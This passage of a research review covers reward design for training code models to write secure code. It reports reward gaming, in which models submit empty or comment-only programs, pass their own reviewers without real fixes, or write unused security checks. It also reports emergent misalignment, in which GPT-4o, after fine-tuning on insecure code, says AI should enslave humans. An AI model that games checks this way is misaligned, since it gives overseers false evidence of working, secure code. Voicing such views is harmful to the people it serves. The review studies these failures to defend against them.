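SecPI's training generalized to new weaknesses far better than SafeCoder's did. When Wang and colleagues trained QwQ 32B only on tasks involving injection flaws, its joint pass rate on memory-safety tasks rose by about 9 points. Training only on memory safety raised the rate on injection tasks by about 25 points. Both figures are approximate because the paper's table seems to have some values in the wrong rows. Training only on Python raised the joint pass rate in the other four languages by 14 points.

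A model can't learn how to escape a web page from examples about memory. It can learn to list what might go wrong and check for each item, and that habit is useful for both. Two other experiments also suggest that SecPI mostly teaches a habit:

- When QwQ 32B learned from its own reasoning under the detailed prompt instead of DeepSeek R1's, its joint pass rate still rose by 8.6 points. No stronger model supplied any knowledge, so the training must have made QwQ 32B use more of what it already had. DeepSeek R1's reasoning raised the rate by 14 points, so a better teacher does add something.
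- When the training tasks were ones that the filter had judged irrelevant to security, the rate rose by 7.6 points. With competition puzzles it fell by 2.3, perhaps because the puzzles gave the teacher so little to reason about that it invented risks.

Without further training, QwQ 32B wrote its best code when the prompt named the exact weakness in the task, which fits the earlier finding that naming the risk helps more than a general reminder. But training on reasoning produced with that prompt was much less effective than training on reasoning produced with SecPI's own prompt. When the prompt names the weakness, the model doesn't have to look for it, so its reasoning doesn't show how to search for one.

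The main uncertainty is whether any of this would help a leading model. The four models that Wang and colleagues trained are all old by late-2026 standards. In Al Mamun and Uddin's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 81% on CWEval without any help, well above the trained QwQ 32B, so it has less to gain on tasks like these. LSCBench leaves far more room for improvement, but nobody seems to have tried SecPI on it or with a coding agent. SecPI might prevent failures like Kimi K3's unsafe settings importer, where the danger is in the code itself. It would probably do less when the right behavior depends on an unstated policy.

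### What insecure examples can teach

Training on insecure code can affect more than the code a model writes. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with vulnerable code and no warning. The model then gave harmful answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to coding. The original GPT-4o never did. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, nor did training on the same vulnerable code when the user had asked for it, so Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intent behind the examples matters more than the flaws. Later studies have found the effect less reliable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found it consistently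 in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, reported that eight open-weight models trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the original questions, though they did become more prone to discrimination. The cause is still in dispute. These results don't suggest that a model that leaves out an escape call intends harm, because the researchers deliberately trained the models on vulnerable code and then looked for bad behavior elsewhere. In Yu and colleagues' tests, 30% of the original GPT-4o's CWEval programs worked but were insecure, yet the model gave no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions.

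## Can security be built into the reward?

Security can be built into the reward, at least in small models. When Yao and colleagues rewarded a model with 7 billion parameters for both passing functional tests and avoiding detectable flaws, the share of its programs that did both rose from 11% to 62%. Rewarding functional tests alone raised it to only 29%. But a model trained this way learns to satisfy whatever check is used to measure security, and insecure code can easily pass some of those checks. Rewards based on running attacks against the program have been the most reliable so far, though they can't enforce unwritten rules.

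### The empty program

The simplest approach adds two scores together. *SecureCodeRL* uses these weights:

reward = 0.6 × function + 0.4 × security

Suppose the function score is the share of functional tests passed, and the security score is 1 if a static analyser finds nothing and 0 if it finds serious flaws. A working, secure program gets a reward of 1.0, and a working but insecure one gets 0.6. An empty program passes no tests but has no flaws, so it gets 0.4.

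The 0.4 reward for an empty program does the most harm on tasks that are too hard for the model. Suppose seven of its eight attempts are broken programs with security flaws, which get 0, and the eighth is empty. GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of its group, so the empty program gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, which teaches the model to submit empty programs on hard tasks.

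Paying for security only when the program works removes this incentive:

reward = works × (0.6 + 0.4 × security)

Here "works" is 1 if the program passes every functional test and 0 otherwise. All eight attempts now get 0, so the model learns nothing from the task, which is better than learning to write empty programs. On tasks the model can solve, a working program still gets 1.0 if it is secure and 0.6 if it isn't.

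Neither formula makes up for a bad functional test. If a test of the greeting page rejects the escaped apostrophe in "O'Brien", the plain pages get 0.6 under both formulas, while the escaped ones get 0.4 under the first and 0 under the second. With six plain pages and two escaped ones, both formulas give the plain pages an advantage of +0.58 and the escaped ones −1.73, the same as with no reward for security. If the test uses "Ada" instead, both kinds of page pass, and the escaped ones get an advantage of +1.73.

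The partial credit in *SecureCodeRL* makes the empty program even more attractive. An empty Python file earns 0.4 for function because it is valid code and runs without an error, which brings its total to 0.64. A program that passes every test but gets the lowest security score earns only 0.60.

In the paper's small pilot, the static analyser Bandit found no problems in any program from the four versions of the model. Every program therefore got full marks for security, and the security term did not distinguish between them. The tasks were competition-style puzzles, which give an attacker little to target. Three of the four versions passed no tests on any of the 20 prompts and still averaged a reward of 0.40, the same as an empty program gets under the simple formula.

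### Static analysers

Yao and colleagues' method, REAL, also uses a weighted sum as its reward, with a penalty of −1 for code that doesn't run. The security part comes from their own static analyser. They trained the same models with each part of the reward alone and with both together. The table shows the results for the 7B model, where "clean" means the analyser found no flaw.

| Reward | SecCodePLT+: works | SecCodePLT+: works and clean | SafeSQL: works | SafeSQL: works and clean |
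|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30% | 11% | 65% | 59% |
| Functional tests only | 78% | 29% | 87% | 4% |
| Analyser only | 34% | 29% | 64% | 64% |
| Both | 76% | 62% | 86% | 86% |

Adding the analyser to the reward slightly lowered the 7B model's functional scores, by about 2 points on SecCodePLT+ and 1 on SafeSQL. The drop was larger for the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters. On SecCodePLT+, 59% of its programs worked when the reward combined functional tests with the analyser, compared with 73% when it used functional tests alone.

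The combined reward also worked better for the larger 7B model than training on example answers. After training on correct, secure answers to the same kind of task, 46% of that model's SecCodePLT+ programs were working and clean. The smallest model did better with the examples, at 46% against 40% with the combined reward. Yao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning needs a reasonably capable model to start from.

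Their early experiments are a clear case of reward gaming, in which a model scores well on a reward without doing what its designers wanted. When the reward depended only on the analyser's verdict, the model learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments. The final results show a milder version on ordinary programming problems, where the analyser looked for style faults. The share of the smallest model's programs with no such faults rose from 22% to 99.8%, while the share that worked fell from 20% to 4%.

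A harder problem is that REAL, like SafeCoder, was graded with the same tool that shaped its training. Le and colleagues later trained models with REAL's reward on the same SecCodePLT+ tasks and graded them with the benchmark's own functional and security tests. The 7B model scored 57%, close to the 62% that Yao and colleagues reported. The 3B model scored 39%, far below the reported 60%. The two teams used different training algorithms, so the grading may not explain the whole difference.

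PurpCode, a 2025 model that also learned from rewards, got its security feedback from fixed rules. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares PurpCode's 14B version with several smaller models. PurpCode scored highest, 89%, on a benchmark that measures only security. On CWEval's C and C++ tasks, which also require the code to work, it scored 25%, while a 7B Qwen model without security training scored 29%. The two started from different models, so this doesn't prove that PurpCode's training did harm, but the 89% is little evidence of how useful its code is.

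### A model that looks for vulnerabilities

A static analyser covers only the weaknesses and languages that somebody has written rules for. Another option is to train a second model to recognise vulnerable code and use its predictions as the reward. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called SecCoderX.

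They started from public collections of vulnerable code. For each example, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe several projects in which such code could appear, then write a request likely to produce the same weakness. This gave them 24,000 tasks covering 24 CWE types. They also trained an 8B model to detect whether a program contains the weakness its task was built around. On four test sets, it flagged 81% of the vulnerable programs on average, but only 59% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable.

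Writing functional tests for 24,000 tasks would have been too expensive, so SecCoderX instead rewards code that resembles the model's answer from before training:

reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

- Format is 1 if the code is properly marked as code.
- Security is 2 if the second model finds no vulnerability, and 0 otherwise.
- Length is 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original answer, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 beyond those limits.
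- Similarity, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the structure of the code matches the original.

An insecure copy of the original answer gets 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. A version that repairs the flaw, adds a few lines and keeps a similarity of 0.8 gets 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6. An empty program gets 1 + 2 − 2 + 2 × (−2) × 1 = −3. The last term therefore turns the security bonus into a penalty when the model makes a program secure by deleting code.

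But this reward doesn't involve running the program. Code of the right length that looks secure gets at least 6 points, three times as much as a working but insecure answer, even if it doesn't work and has nothing in common with the original. The design stops the model from writing too little, but only the similarity term encourages it to keep the program working. When Wu, Du and colleagues removed that term, the functional score fell by 5.6 points.

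Their score gives each secure program credit for the share of functional tests it passes. Averaged over two benchmarks, it rose by 2.0 to 3.5 points for the three models they trained. The paper describes this as an improvement of about 10%, which is relative to the starting score. On CWEval alone, the Qwen 7B model improved from 32.9% to 34.3% and CodeLlama 7B got slightly worse. The other benchmark has no functional tests, so Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the code met the request.

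These gains are small, but the older methods did much worse in the same comparison. ProSec lowered the combined score of each of the three models, in one case from 28% to 13%. This suggests that ProSec, which Dai and colleagues didn't test, has the same weakness as SafeCoder.

### Rewarding the line that matters

A single score for a whole program doesn't show which part earned it. In the repaired greeting page, only the call to `escape()` fixes the security flaw, but the reward applies equally to every token.

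Quan and colleagues tried to fix this with a method called SRCode. A larger teacher model reads each program and marks the tokens that protect it, and each marked token gets a fixed bonus. If the teacher finds vulnerabilities, it also sets a penalty based on their number and severity, which training spreads evenly over the program. For the greeting page, the bonus would go to the tokens of the escape call.

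On CWEval's C and C++ tasks, the full method raised Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's joint pass rate from 28.9% to 38.5%. There are only 52 such tasks, so the model solved about five more. The same training without the token bonuses reached 30.8%, so the bonuses accounted for about four of the five. The model lost no general coding ability. Its score rose from 65.9% to 69.5% on one benchmark and stayed at 64.8% on another.

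The bonus could itself lead to reward gaming. The formula doesn't limit the number of protective tokens in a program, so a model could get a larger bonus by adding useless checks. Quan and colleagues don't report this happening. They do acknowledge that the training can only be as good as the teacher's knowledge of security.

*SecCodePRM* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026) scores code in larger pieces. The model rates each block as it appears, from −1 for clearly vulnerable to 1 for clearly safe. It then averages the ratings, giving low ones more weight because one bad block can make a whole program vulnerable. For example, three blocks rated 0.9, 0.9 and −0.8 have a plain average of 0.33, which looks fairly safe, but the simplest version of the weighted average is −0.35.

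While preparing the training data, Yu, Mangal and colleagues found that the vulnerable examples in two widely used collections were up to three times as long as the safe ones. A model trained on these collections could do well just by treating long programs as dangerous, and using it as a reward would have taught coding assistants to write short code. The researchers left both collections out.

Using the ratings to choose among 20 candidate programs raised the share of CWEval programs that were both working and secure by 13 percentage points. The ratings were not used to train the model that wrote the programs. Training is a tougher test of a rating because the model adjusts to the rating over thousands of attempts, which gives it many more chances to find the rating's mistakes.

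### Running attacks instead of reading code

All the security scores so far come from reading the code, but FALCON, developed by Le and colleagues, runs attacks on it. Writing good attacks automatically is difficult because a normal test needs both a hostile input and the correct response to it. Models often get the response wrong, so FALCON separates the two tasks.

An attacking model first reads the task and the program, then writes short scripts called probes. Each probe calls the program with a hostile input or in an environment set up for an attack. For example, a probe might place a file with a unique marker outside the folder the program should stay in, then request that file from the program. The probe records what happens without specifying what should happen.

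FALCON then checks that the probe is a valid test. It rejects any probe that replaces the function under attack with its own version, or that opens the secret file itself and reports a leak. After running the remaining probes, it checks that the program under attack caused the recorded behavior. In tests with coding agents, these checks rejected 11% of 24,515 probes.

The verdict comes in up to three steps:

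1. If the program crashed with a memory error, it is insecure.
2. If not, 21 detectors look for signs of a successful attack, such as the secret marker in the program's output or a live script in a returned page. Two of them cover log injection and response splitting, which even the newest models rarely prevent.
3. If the case is still unclear, a language model reads the record of what happened and decides.

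FALCON skips the third step during training. A program loses its security reward only if it crashes or sets off a detector. Le and colleagues chose this because false alarms would punish correct code and make the model too cautious. But a program also gets the full security reward when no valid probe reaches it, and that may well include an empty program.

The detectors are accurate when the right attack is run. Le and colleagues ran CWEval's own attacks and compared the detectors' verdicts with the known answers. The first two steps were right 97.5% of the time, compared with 57% for CodeQL and 61% for GPT-5.2, which both read the code instead of running attacks.

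Finding the right attack can take several attempts. When GPT-5.4 attacked its own CWEval programs with a single probe each, FALCON found a vulnerability in 20% of them. That share rose to 36% with five to ten probes and 40% with ten to twenty. It was still rising at the largest number of probes, so some vulnerabilities probably went undetected.

Le and colleagues first tested FALCON without training. GPT-5.4 mini wrote programs for CWEval and then had up to four chances to repair them, guided by one of four kinds of feedback. The table compares how much the code improved as measured by the feedback itself and by CWEval's hidden tests.

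| Source of feedback | Improvement by its own verdict (points) | Improvement in joint pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 | 25.2 |
| CodeQL | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| A model that reads the code | 16.0 | 0 |
| A model that writes complete tests | 11.8 | −1.7 |

The last two rows show the same danger as reward gaming, even though the model wasn't being trained. It kept changing the code until the reviewer approved it, but the code was no better. FALCON's advantage was much smaller when agents worked on whole projects in SusVibes. It raised the share of solutions that met the benchmark's security standard by 3 to 5 percentage points, and about three quarters of the solutions still did not meet it.

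### Six rewards, the same tasks

Le and colleagues then used FALCON as a training reward and compared it directly with two of the others. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 655 tasks from SecCodePLT+. Half the reward came from functional tests and half from one of six security scores. They kept everything else the same and repeated each run three times with different random starts.

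A small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote one fixed set of probes for each task before training began, because generating new attacks for every attempt would have taken too many resources. The results are joint pass rates on 164 other tasks, graded by tests that were not used in any of the rewards.

| Security half of the reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL's static analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
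| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

All six rewards rose steadily during training. But when the 3B model trained with REAL's analyser or SecCodePRM alone, its joint pass rate on the other tasks eventually started to fall while its reward kept rising. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought every run was going well. This result is the best measurement of reward gaming in secure coding so far, because an independent test shows when a higher reward stopped meaning better code.

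Averaging REAL and SecCodePRM didn't help, but adding either one to FALCON did. One plausible reason is that REAL and SecCodePRM both score code by reading it, so both may score the same misleading code wrongly. FALCON instead misses a flaw when none of its probes triggers it, and a score based on reading the code can sometimes catch that flaw.

The comparison is limited because Le and colleagues ran it themselves, on small models and short Python tasks. They report only the joint pass rate for these runs, so it isn't clear whether any of the rewards made the code less likely to work. Fixed probes could also teach a model to block only the particular attacks they test. For instance, it might learn to remove the word "script" from a visitor's name but leave the page open to scripts hidden in an image tag.

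### The missing seventh run

Le and colleagues didn't include a run that rewarded functional tests alone, although this would only have required setting the security half of the reward to zero. The runs by Yao and colleagues therefore remain the best evidence of how such a reward affects security.

When Wu, Du and colleagues trained a Qwen 7B model without the security part of SecCoderX's reward, the model wrote secure code in 48.1% of cases, almost the same as the 47.6% before any training. This fits the idea that a reward that ignores security can leave it unchanged. However, the rest of the reward was based on the code's length and format, so the result doesn't show what functional tests would have done.

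### Which improvements hold up?

Most of these papers compare a trained model with the same model before training. Kadam argues that this is too easy a test. Many methods use extra computing, and a simple way to use it is to generate several programs and keep the one that a static analyser and other checks rank highest. In October 2026, Kadam's review tested 66 published methods for improving code quality against this approach, using Gemma 4 31B.

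Of the 66 methods, 51 improved what they were designed to improve compared with a single attempt. Only one did better than choosing the best of several attempts by more than the margin of error, and one or two would be expected to do so by luck alone. Another 22 did worse than choosing the best of several attempts.

The methods aimed at security reduced warnings from detection tools far more often than they increased the share of code that was both working and secure. Training methods beat the simple approach only on the number of issues counted by their own analysers. Kadam also found reports of reward gaming elsewhere in the 628 studies reviewed, including repairs that passed an analyser's checks but did not satisfy human reviewers.

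Kadam recommends judging a method by measures that were not used in it, and comparing it with repeated attempts that use the same amount of computing. Le and colleagues' training runs meet the first condition but not the second. FALCON's advantage over REAL's analyser is probably genuine, since the two had identical budgets and were graded by independent tests. It is still unknown whether a model trained with FALCON beats an ordinary model that gets several tries. Even if it only matched the ordinary model, training could be worthwhile, because most people use the first program they get.

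REAL's results are harder to judge because the 7B model's score held up reasonably well under independent tests, but the 3B model's did not. The improvements from SecCoderX and SRCode are small enough that a different set of tasks could erase them.

### Attacks for every task

Good security tests take a lot of expert work. For LSCBench, Wu and colleagues began with 326 vulnerabilities that experts had selected or written. The experts had to replace all the existing tests for the public vulnerabilities, because many of those tests only searched the program's text. Of the 326 vulnerabilities, 247 passed every check, and the final benchmark uses 150. SecCoderX trained on 24,000 tasks, too many for anyone to check the tests with the same care.

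FALCON greatly reduces the resources needed for attacks, but it can detect a broken rule only if the task specifies the rule. Its detector for access control checks whether a protected record reached someone "the task designates unauthorised". If the task doesn't specify whether support staff may see a customer's orders, the detector has nothing to compare the program's behavior with. The detectors for weak encryption have the same limit, since the task must specify which methods are forbidden or how long a key must be.

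This matters because leading models did worst on unstated rules in LSCBench, even with a security reminder. A reward based on attacks could teach a model to use a safe YAML loader every time, but it would have more trouble teaching the model which files a particular company considers private.

### Scoring the threat model

Wu and colleagues suggest training with "supervision that scores the threat model as well as the behavior". A threat model describes who might attack a program, what they can control and what needs protecting. They make the suggestion in one sentence and don't explain how the scoring would work.

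In one possible version, the model would write down its assumptions before or alongside the code. For the page of customer orders, it might note that the request doesn't mention support staff, so it let only the customer see the orders. A grader could give credit for noticing the question of staff access, even though no test could determine the right answer. The owner would also learn there was a decision to make.

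The grader would need a threat model for each program, describing the threats that matter. Past vulnerabilities could supply this information, because the official fix shows which rule the developers had failed to enforce. In the LocalAI task, for example, a good threat model would include the possibility that a user asks for files outside the model folder.

A model could easily game this kind of reward if the written account earned credit by itself, because it could list every weakness it knows and then ignore the list. GLM-5.3 wrote security checks that its programs never called, and SecPI's training made QwQ 32B mention security in all its reasoning without making all its code secure. It would be safer to give credit for a threat only when the program survives an attack based on it, and to keep separate credit for questions that only the owner can answer.

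Wu and colleagues also suggest training agents on the whole job of writing a program, testing its security and repairing the flaws they find. FALCON's results suggest that the agent's own tests shouldn't decide the reward, since GPT-5.4 mini passed tests of that kind without making its code any more secure. The final grade would have to come from an independent set of attacks. Wu and colleagues present both of their ideas as proposals and don't say whether Alibaba trains its Qwen models with a security reward.
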